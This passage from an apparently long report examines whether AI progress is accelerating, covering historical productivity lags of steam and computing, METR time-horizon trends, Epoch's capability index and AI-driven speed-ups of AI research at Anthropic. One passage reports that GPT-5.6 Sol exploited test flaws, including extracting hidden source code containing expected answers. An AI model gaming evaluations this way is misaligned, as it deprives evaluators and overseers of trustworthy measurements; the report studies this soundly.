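| Computing and telecommunications, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

(The American figures are per hour of work.)

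Steam raised British output per worker by only about 1 percent over the seventy years to 1830, the period most people associate with the steam engine. Its contribution peaked about 80 years after James Watt patented his engine in 1769, and even the peak rate would have raised output per worker by only 8 percent in twenty years. These estimates leave out indirect benefits, such as the trade that steamships made possible. Crafts thinks including them would make steam's effect larger but concentrate it even more in the later nineteenth century.

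Much of this delay came from the time it took to improve the engine. A Watt engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal to do the work that a high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century did with 5. In the Manchester area, a year's steam power cost about £20 per horsepower in both 1800 and 1830, then fell to £13 by 1850 and £8 by 1870. Water power remained cheaper for many mills until then. Applying the 80-year lag to AI therefore assumes that AI will both improve and spread as slowly as the steam engine did.

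### The computer puzzle and the J-curve

Crafts's figures make Solow's puzzle look less strange. American output per hour grew by only 1.36 percent a year between 1974 and 1990, but computing and telecommunications accounted for half of that growth, which was already more than steam had ever contributed. Productivity growth in the rest of the economy had slowed. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts suggests that the real paradox is why economists expected a larger effect so soon.

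David thought firms had not yet reorganised around the computer. Many used personal computers as terminals for their existing mainframes, much as factories with group drive had kept their shafts and belts. New software also created new work, such as troubleshooting and learning the next version.

The productivity gains from computing arrived in the mid-1990s. Growth in output per hour rose from 1.54 percent a year in 1991–1995 to 2.43 percent in 1996–2001, and computing's growing contribution was large enough to account for the entire increase. But the acceleration lasted only about a decade. Syverson (2022) reports in *The Productivity J-Curve* that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries. Even during the boom, American productivity grew no faster than it had in the 1950s and 1960s. If AI follows the same path as computing, it will therefore add one or two percentage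 points to growth for some years, which is far short of explosive growth.

Some of the slow growth may also be a measurement error. Suppose a company has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. For five years, ten of them redesign procedures and retrain colleagues, so output falls to 90 units a year. When they return to production, the better procedures raise output to 110. Official statistics would show productivity falling by 10 percent and then jumping by 22 percent. If statisticians had counted the redesign as an investment worth ten units a year, they would have recorded no fall and treated the later gain as a return on that investment.

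In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) named this pattern after its shape, a dip in measured productivity followed by a rise. After adjusting American data for such hidden investments in software and hardware, they put total factor productivity 15.9 percent above the official level at the end of 2017. In the 2018 version of the paper, the gap at the end of 2004 was 11.3 percent. These estimates imply that official figures understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. That is too little to explain the slowdown after 2004, especially as the adjustment also raises growth in earlier years.

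The 2018 version also found a small but growing effect from AI-related investment, so official figures may understate growth for this reason too.

### AI's own booms and winters

AI's past disappointments came from technical limits rather than slow adoption. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. Programs of the time solved small puzzles but failed on larger versions because the number of possibilities to search grew too fast. After a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, the British government cut most of its support for AI research, and American military funders also became more sceptical.

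Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, which stored specialists' knowledge as thousands of hand-written rules. Companies bought them, and Japan launched a large national programme to build computers for AI. But the systems were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their rules didn't cover. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, and a second "AI winter" followed.

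Someone writing in 2015 had good reason to expect a third AI winter. Both previous booms had ended in winters because methods that impressed people in demonstrations failed on larger or messier problems. After two winters in two booms, Laplace's rule gives a three-in-four chance that the next boom will end the same way.

That reason is now much weaker. Today's methods have kept improving as developers used more computing power and data, and they have resolved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to resolve for decades. More than a billion people use the resulting systems. Funding could still collapse, but the cause would have to be different from before. Research also continued through the winters. In 1989, as the second began, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits, using a design that later became standard in image recognition.

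### AI as normal technology

The main current argument from slow diffusion is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They argue that its effects may be enormous but will arrive over decades, and that people will remain able to control them. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to use those products. Each stage has its own pace, and a breakthrough in methods does little to speed up adoption.

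"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of its examples is a tool from the health-records company Epic that was meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested the tool on hospital patients, it missed two-thirds of the cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor later clarified the limits of the argument in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with forecasters who expect superhuman AI soon. They agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. The two groups still disagree about how likely that is. Given this concession, the history of electricity is relevant to AI only up to a certain level of capability, and we can't use it to predict when AI will reach that level.

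Adoption figures give some support to both sides. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 55 percent of American adults under 65 used generative AI in August 2025, less than three years after the release of ChatGPT. Three years after their mass-market debuts, the personal computer had reached 20 percent and the internet 30 percent. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that trying a chatbot costs far less than buying a computer did. Workers also used generative AI for only about 6 percent of their working hours, and firms have been slower to adopt AI than individuals. In a US Census Bureau survey, roughly 18 percent of firms were using AI in some part of their business at the end of 2025. Much of this use probably resembles the motor at Taftville, in that AI does one step of an otherwise unchanged process.

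Critics of the argument reply that software spreads faster than machinery. A factory owner who wanted unit drive needed new motors, new tools and often a new building, whereas an AI company can give all its customers a better model overnight. Those customers still have to change how they work, but they don't have to wait for a building to wear out.

AI can also do some of the reorganising. A company might need to reorganise little to use a system that could do a whole job, because it could give the system instructions and a login, as it would a new employee working from home. Neither point would do much to shorten delays caused by regulators, courts or construction.

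The most important reply for an intelligence explosion is that AI companies can use their own systems for research without waiting for anyone else to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI has to learn many skills from real use, as self-driving cars did over years of gradually expanding service. This is persuasive for driving and medicine, but much less so for programming and mathematics, the skills AI research uses most, because a computer can check the answers.

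### Railways, fibre and data centres

Investment in AI has run ahead of its diffusion. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to about $740 billion on capital projects in 2026. The four spent about $410 billion in 2025. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) cites Bloomberg's count that these companies and Oracle have committed to over $3 trillion in future spending. That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

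Relative to the economy, the AI boom is larger than the telecom boom but well short of the British railway mania. The four companies' spending for 2026 equals about 2.3 percent of American GDP, although some of it goes abroad or to uses other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. American telecom companies invested a little over 1 percent of GDP at the height of their boom in 2000. British railway investment reached about 7 percent of GDP in 1847, according to the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who studies financial manias. By 1855 the railways' capital was worth 30 percent of British GDP, a share that would be more than $9 trillion in today's United States.

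The AI build-out also differs from the railway and telecom booms in how it is funded and how long its assets last. Telecom companies borrowed heavily, and many went bankrupt. The largest AI investors have very profitable businesses to draw on, though The Next Web reports that the build-out has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their operations bring in. Railway lines and optical fibre last for decades, so users got them cheaply after the crash. AI chips become outdated within several years, although the buildings and power connections last longer.

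Shares can crash while the technology behind them keeps improving, because prices depend on expected profits. If investors expect AI revenue to grow tenfold, they may lose a great deal of money even if it grows fivefold. Competition can also cause losses for investors by passing the technology's benefits to customers. Internet traffic kept growing rapidly after the telecom crash. British trains ran about 60 million miles a year in the early 1850s, soon after the railway mania collapsed, and 200 million by the mid-1870s. Crafts estimates that railways contributed more to productivity growth in the twenty years after 1850 than in the twenty years before.

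A long crash could still delay the next generation of models by years. Judging whether capability was rising would require looking at what new models could do and how much computing power they needed. Share prices would be a poor substitute in a boom as well, since investors paid high prices for shares in railway lines that were never built.

### What a handful of cases can show

Steam, electricity and computing appear in almost every study of this kind because they succeeded. David recalls that nuclear power once inspired similar hopes, with promises of electricity too cheap to meter. A fair sample would include technologies like nuclear power, whose early disappointments did not lead to a later surge. Without them, the history shows that a technology can succeed after a slow start, but not how often this happens.

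The lags also depend on the starting date. Steam took about 80 years from Watt's patent to its peak contribution, electricity about 40 from Edison's stations, and computing about 25 from the microprocessor. Each lag is roughly half to two-thirds of the one before, which would suggest about 15 years for AI. But steam took about 140 years counted from Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, and computing took 50 from the first electronic computers. For AI, the count could start with the field's founding conference in 1956, the neural-network breakthroughs of 2012 or the release of ChatGPT in 2022, so a 15-year lag could end in 1971, 2027 or 2037.

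David warned against using the dynamo to predict the computer's path, which he thought would depend on decisions that companies and governments had yet to make. The cases are more useful for identifying what caused the delays. Mill owners waited for better boilers, cheap power and suitable machine tools, and for old buildings to wear out. A forecaster can ask what each AI application would have to wait for, and whether AI could supply it. A hospital might have to wait for clinical trials, liability rules and staff training, while a laboratory that uses AI to improve its own software may need little more than computing power and time to run experiments.

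## Performance trends in computing and AI

Histories of adoption show when a technology began to matter to the economy. Engineers can measure the technology itself much sooner, by counting calculations per dollar or testing how difficult a task a machine can complete. Forecasters have fitted exponentials, S-curves and hyperbolas to these measurements, sometimes to the same few dozen data points.

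### A century of computing

Kurzweil's claim that successive S-curves join into an accelerating trend relies mainly on a chart of how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy. The chart covers five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. An exponential trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but Kurzweil's points bend upwards. Kurzweil estimates that the doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by 2001.

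Béla Nagy, J. Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested this kind of claim in *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology* (2011). They examined six data series on storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. For all six, they could reject a constant doubling time but not a shrinking one.

That result doesn't require smooth acceleration. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), Nordhaus found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, when electronics began to replace mechanical parts. A slow exponential followed by a faster one also looks faster than exponential when a researcher fits a single curve to both.

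The doubling time also stopped shrinking. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu found that the calculations per dollar of graphics chips doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. That is a 64-fold gain in 15 years, whereas doubling every year would have given about 33,000-fold. AI chips gained considerably more than 64-fold because their makers added faster, less precise arithmetic, but still far less than Kurzweil's trend would have required. Computing moved from one S-curve to the next for a century, but progress on the newest curve was slower than the pattern implied.

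### Does progress follow the calendar or production?

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six simple laws using cost and production records for 62 technologies. They fitted each law to the early part of a record and checked its forecasts against the rest. Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage with every doubling of cumulative production, gave the most accurate forecasts. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, was almost as accurate.

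Wright's law and Moore's law performed almost equally well because production usually grew exponentially while costs fell exponentially. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative production cuts costs by 20 percent, and that cumulative production doubles every two years. Both laws then forecast a 20 percent fall every two years. If annual production stops growing, the next doubling takes 2.9 years and the one after that 5.8, so Wright's law forecasts that costs will fall more slowly, while Moore's law still forecasts a 20 percent fall every two years.

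A steady curve of performance over time can't show whether time or effort produced the improvement. In the chip industry, for example, research effort grew over the same period. AI has the same problem, because spending on computing power has grown exponentially along with performance.

### METR's time horizon

AI performance is harder to put on a scale than cost. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, proposed the time horizon as a solution in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Their 170 tasks came from three collections: 66 very short software tasks, a broad set in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and research engineering problems meant to take an expert about eight hours.

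METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks. It then fits a curve to each AI system's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the system's time horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the system succeeds on 80 percent of half-hour tasks, 50 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. Real systems can be less reliable than this. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives its horizon at 80 percent reliability as 25 minutes.

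Success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean a system can work alone for two hours or do everything a person can do in that time.

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of leading models against their release dates and found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. An exponential fitted the data far better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The best model in early 2025 had a horizon of about 50 minutes. A working month is about 200 times as long, or 7.6 doublings, so if the trend continued, horizons would reach a working month about four and a half years later.

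Newer estimates soon suggested that this forecast was too slow. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. At that rate, the time horizon would grow from 50 minutes to a month in less than three years. However, the old suite gave 165 days for the same period, so some of the change came from the new set of tasks, and the error ranges of the two estimates overlap.

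### Measuring beyond a day's work

The newest horizons matter most for detecting acceleration but are the least certain. Cotra had forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, Cotra judged that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Date | Time horizon (95% range, where given) |
|---|---|---|
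| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (5.3–66) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | June 2026 | 11.3 hours (5–40) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | June 2026 | 71 hours (13–11,400) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | June 2026 | over 270 hours |

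The three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from one set of test runs. METR (2026) found that the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Since May 2026 it has also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its test suite has too few long tasks that current models fail.

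The doubling time is more reliable than the individual horizons. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, although plausible errors could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An untested possibility is that METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, whose fast times would make long tasks look shorter than they are and hide some of the recent growth.

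Multiplying task length by a given factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models' time horizons had passed 30 minutes by early 2025 and then grew at least as fast as before, even though the same proportional increase now required a larger step in difficulty. This suggests that the recent speed-up is real.

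*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newest results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The evidence for exponential improvement is therefore strong for work that a computer can check, but much weaker for choosing what to work on.

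### An S-curve fitted to the same data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as an exponential. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. Its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, so on this reading the steepest growth was already over.

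The result depends on how Ge and colleagues measured errors. For this curve, they minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimises squared errors in its logarithm, which treats a mistake of a given percentage the same at any length. Suppose a curve gives 10 minutes for an early model whose true horizon is 1 minute, and misses a recent model's 3-hour horizon by 20 percent. The errors are 9 minutes and 36 minutes, so after squaring, the recent error counts 16 times as much as the early one. On the logarithmic scale, the early error counts about 160 times as much as the recent one. The simple S-curve therefore depends mostly on the last few models, whose horizons had risen roughly in a straight line for about a year.

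Later results have ruled that curve out. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. Leading models had horizons of roughly one and a half to two hours in mid-2025, which puts the ceiling at about three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 passed that ceiling in November 2025, and even the bottom of the range for Opus 4.6 exceeds it. Opus 4.6 was also ahead of the original exponential, since seven-month doublings from Opus 4.5 would have given about 6.4 hours.

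Ge and colleagues put more weight on a two-part statistical model, which they fitted to the chance of success on each task. It multiplies the ability of a base model by a gain from reasoning, the step-by-step working that developers began training models to do in 2024. Each part follows its own S-curve. The base model's curve reached its inflection point in November 2024, and they projected that the reasoning curve would reach its own on 6 June 2026. Their forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened.

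This model uses Kurzweil's idea and adds a proof. Ge and colleagues show that when several S-curves multiply together, growth is exponential at first but slows as each curve passes its inflection point. With three equal curves, the combined growth rate falls from 3 to 2 to 1 and then to zero. Growth then continues only if new methods arrive, as in Kurzweil's theory.

Reasoning was a large step of this kind. A 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that, on some benchmarks, it was as big an improvement as the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. The two-part model predicts a plateau if nothing comparable follows, but it can't predict whether something will. Ge and colleagues leave that question to specialists.

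The plateau in Ge and colleagues' model has not appeared so far. After its inflection point, the reasoning part of the model can at most double, while METR's recent trend doubles the whole horizon in a little over four months. The two forecasts should therefore differ clearly by December 2026, and METR's November results still follow an exponential on checkable tasks, though noise at long task lengths could hide a modest slowdown. Ge and colleagues presented their model as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast, and acknowledged that their comparison of fits was unfair because the curves minimise different errors. Their general warning about extrapolation is still sound.

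### A composite index

A trend that depends on one set of tasks may reflect the peculiarities of those tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which gives every model a capability score and every benchmark a difficulty score, and assumes that results on each benchmark follow an S-curve as capability rises. If models A and B are tested on an easy benchmark, and B and C on a hard one, B's results link the two benchmarks, so A can be compared with C. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

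Growth in the index has accelerated once. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and by 14 points a year among reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures of capability. Like Nagy and colleagues, Epoch fitted each curve to early data and scored its forecasts of later data. Three measures had sped up: the index, the logarithm of METR's horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines, one for each type of model, described these three best overall. Other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine the exact form of the growth.

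The fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained them for. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared, so a change in its trend would have been hard to detect.

New scores favour a step in the rate of progress over continuing acceleration. Epoch drew its line using models released up to June 2026, and the line reached 165.8 in mid-September. GPT-6 Astra, which was not in the data, scored 166. An ever-steeper curve would have put it higher, though the forecast's 90 percent range, from 162 to 171, leaves room for some acceleration or slowing. (In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced a new statistical method for the index, so comparisons with later scores need a recalculated line.)

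As with chess ratings, a straight line on this index does not necessarily mean linear progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has steps that each represent the same amount of improvement. A change in trend that appears at the same date on several scales is harder to dismiss. But the three measures that show acceleration all concentrate on mathematics and programming, where automatic checking makes training easier.

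### Why saturated benchmarks can't settle the question

Most benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, which can't exceed 100, so scores eventually level off even if models keep improving. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which leading models have scored between 88 and 93 percent since 2024. Over the same period, the time horizon on METR's tasks rose from minutes to hours.

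The table shows a hypothetical benchmark under three capability trajectories that are identical until year 3. Capability is defined as the log-odds of a correct answer.

| Year | Steady progress: capability (score) | Accelerating: capability (score) | Levelling off: capability (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 (12%) | −2 (12%) | −2 (12%) |
| 2 | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) |
| 3 | 2 (88%) | 2 (88%) | 2 (88%) |
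| 4 | 4 (98%) | 6 (99.8%) | 3 (95%) |
| 5 | 6 (99.8%) | 12 (almost 100%) | 3.5 (97%) |

By year 5, capability in the accelerating case is more than three times as high as in the case that levels off, but the scores differ by only 3 points. A test with 100 questions has a margin of error about that large, and a few errors in the answer key would hide the difference. The accelerating case also has the flattest score curve at the end, so a forecaster who looked only at scores might mistake it for a plateau.

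Some benchmarks are now too close to their maximum scores to register much further improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a security test. Composite measures such as Epoch's index avoid this ceiling only while some of their benchmarks remain hard, and METR's time horizon avoids it only while long enough tasks are available. The next acceleration or slowdown could therefore be under way for some time before benchmark scores show it.

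### More spending or feedback?

A steeper trend is what the accelerating account predicts, but money could produce one too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, explain METR's trend without any feedback from AI to research. They assume that a model's horizon depends on its training computation and its algorithms, and that computing power for experiments limits how fast algorithms improve. This gives:

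growth rate of horizon = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth rate of computing power

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training computation rises by 1 percent, and λ/β is r, the returns to research effort, with experiments as the effort. With estimates of 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for r, the horizon grows about 89 percent as fast as computing power. At OpenAI, the two grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025.

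In Whitfill and colleagues' model, halving the growth in computing power also halves the growth in the time horizon. When they applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, a one-month horizon arrived in 2033 instead of 2029. They assumed there was no feedback, so the model's good fit doesn't disprove feedback, but it does show that AI performance can grow exponentially at a steady rate without it.

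AI progress sped up in 2024, possibly because developers changed how they used their computing power, since steady growth in that power doesn't explain the change. Reasoning models rely on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and initially took a small share of the training budget. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the faster pace will end in 2026 or 2027, once that share is large. For example, if the total budget triples each year and spending on reinforcement learning grows tenfold from a starting share of 1 percent, its share rises to 3, 11 and 37 percent over three years. A fourth year of tenfold growth would take more than the whole budget, so spending on reinforcement learning could not keep growing faster than the total for long.

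The timing also counts against feedback as the cause of the 2024 break. Leading models then had time horizons of less than an hour, so they could have done only a small part of AI research. That argument doesn't apply to models with horizons of a day or more. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives another reason to expect faster growth. A system that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks may need few new skills to do so over several months, so horizons could rise sharply even if AI did no AI research. Detecting feedback therefore requires records of the computing power, researchers' time and AI labour that went into each model, as well as its score and release date.

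## AI in AI research: measuring the feedback loop

AI companies have begun to publish a few of these records. Chan and colleagues use them to argue that AI systems are quickly taking over AI research, and that progress could keep accelerating once they have taken over all of it. Anthropic reported that its AI systems completed 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March. Chan and colleagues judge whether a fully automated loop would speed up by using historical estimates that put r, the returns to research effort, between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

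Anthropic measured the 26 percent, but the tenfold speed-up is a model's estimate for a fully automated laboratory, which nobody has built yet. There is now also some evidence about the stage in between, when people and AI systems do the research together.

### What a share of the work means

AI can do a quarter of the work without making research much faster. Suppose Anthropic's staff do as much as before, and AI's additional work makes up 26 percent of the new total. Output is then 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times the old level if AI's work is as valuable as the staff's. It may be less valuable, because people tend to give AI the tasks that are easiest to specify and new ones that weren't worth doing by hand. But the 26 percent excludes the help AI gives under closer supervision.

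The two figures also provide little basis for forecasting. A straight line through them reaches 51 percent by January 2027, and an S-curve through the same points reaches 92 percent.

According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026. In a summary of their paper, they note that by September 2026 OpenAI was reporting that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. But OpenAI also found that GPT-6 failed some research debugging tasks that the company's experienced researchers could solve in hours or days.

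### How much faster researchers work

The obvious way to measure a speed-up is to randomly allow AI on some tasks and forbid it on others, as METR did with open-source developers in early 2025. According to Kwa (2026), the developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them about 20 percent slower. They were using models from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now far out of date.

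METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools but could not get a reliable estimate. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably excluded the people who gain most from it. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, so METR could not measure how long a single task took. METR (2026) thinks developers probably work faster with AI now, but the experiment can't show by how much.

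Surveys are easier to run than experiments but less reliable. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median reported increase was 1.4 to 2 times for the value of respondents' work and 3 times for their speed. These estimates should be discounted considerably, because developers in the 2025 experiment misjudged even the direction of the effect.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to infer the speed-up from the amount of code instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and AI gives no help with the other half, a standard economic model gives:

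researcher speed-up = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 = 2.83

If each piece of code required a fixed amount of thinking and writing, those tasks would become a bottleneck. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the output of code, because researchers would have at most twice as much time for everything else. The eightfold increase suggests that research is less rigid than this, as long as the extra code is worth having.

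Lines of code may overstate how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers. In METR's 2025 experiment, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is longer to a similar degree, the estimated researcher speed-up falls to about 2. Researchers may also write programs they would once have done without, partly because writing them has become fun. Kwa estimates a speed-up of about 2.5 but notes that others at METR disagree.

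A faster researcher still has to wait for experiments. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

research speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

By this formula, researchers who work 2.83 times as fast on the same chips advance research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace of research takes a labour speed-up of about 3.5. Estimates of this conversion vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the labour speed-up needed to double AI progress as a whole at about 5. Anthropic had claimed that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing, which would mean about 40.

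### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The alternative is to measure how fast the models themselves improve and then ask why. METR did so at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data on benchmark scores, training computation and staffing, including data on unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The central estimate on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index is about 1.9 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, although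 other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If that means 80 percent of the extra pace, Anthropic would still be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

The "twice as fast" estimate is less certain than it sounds. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure or METR's judgement that no obvious bottleneck would stop a further acceleration over the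 next year.

An acceleration of this size is not in itself a sign of feedback, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration to April 2024, when AI systems could do very little AI research. For the new estimate, however, METR's staff saw the company's records of computing power and staffing, so they could rule out explanations that an outside observer couldn't. Their judgement deserves weight, though less than a published calculation would.

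Doubled progress would imply that researchers are working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in three steps:

- Better software is only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs. To double the total, software progress has to be 2 to 3 times as fast.
- Software progress in turn depends on both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and the number of chips is given, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
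- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the necessary speed-up may have grown to about 10 times.

Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 12. Kwa's estimate, from code merged a few months earlier, was only about 2.5. Applying Cotra's first two steps in reverse to 2.5 gives overall progress 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as before, close to the figure METR obtained when it included other companies' models. Either researchers became much faster over the summer, or the true acceleration is nearer 1.4 than 2, or the conversion between researchers' speed and overall progress is wrong. More than one of these could be true, and determining which would require the data that Anthropic redacted.

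Anthropic would cross its policy threshold for this kind of acceleration if progress became twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research was plausibly the cause. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that the company has already crossed this threshold, while Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently" cross it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July were low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

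### How researchers estimate r

A one-off doubling of the pace of progress would not be an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues judge that AI's contribution is not yet large enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips, but that newer systems are probably getting close. Whether progress would continue to accelerate after that point depends on r.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), argues from past data that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Such arguments use an estimate like the one for transistors. Researchers count how many times a field's software has doubled in efficiency and divide by how many times research effort in the field has doubled. They can measure efficiency, for example, by how much less computation the software needs to reach the same score.

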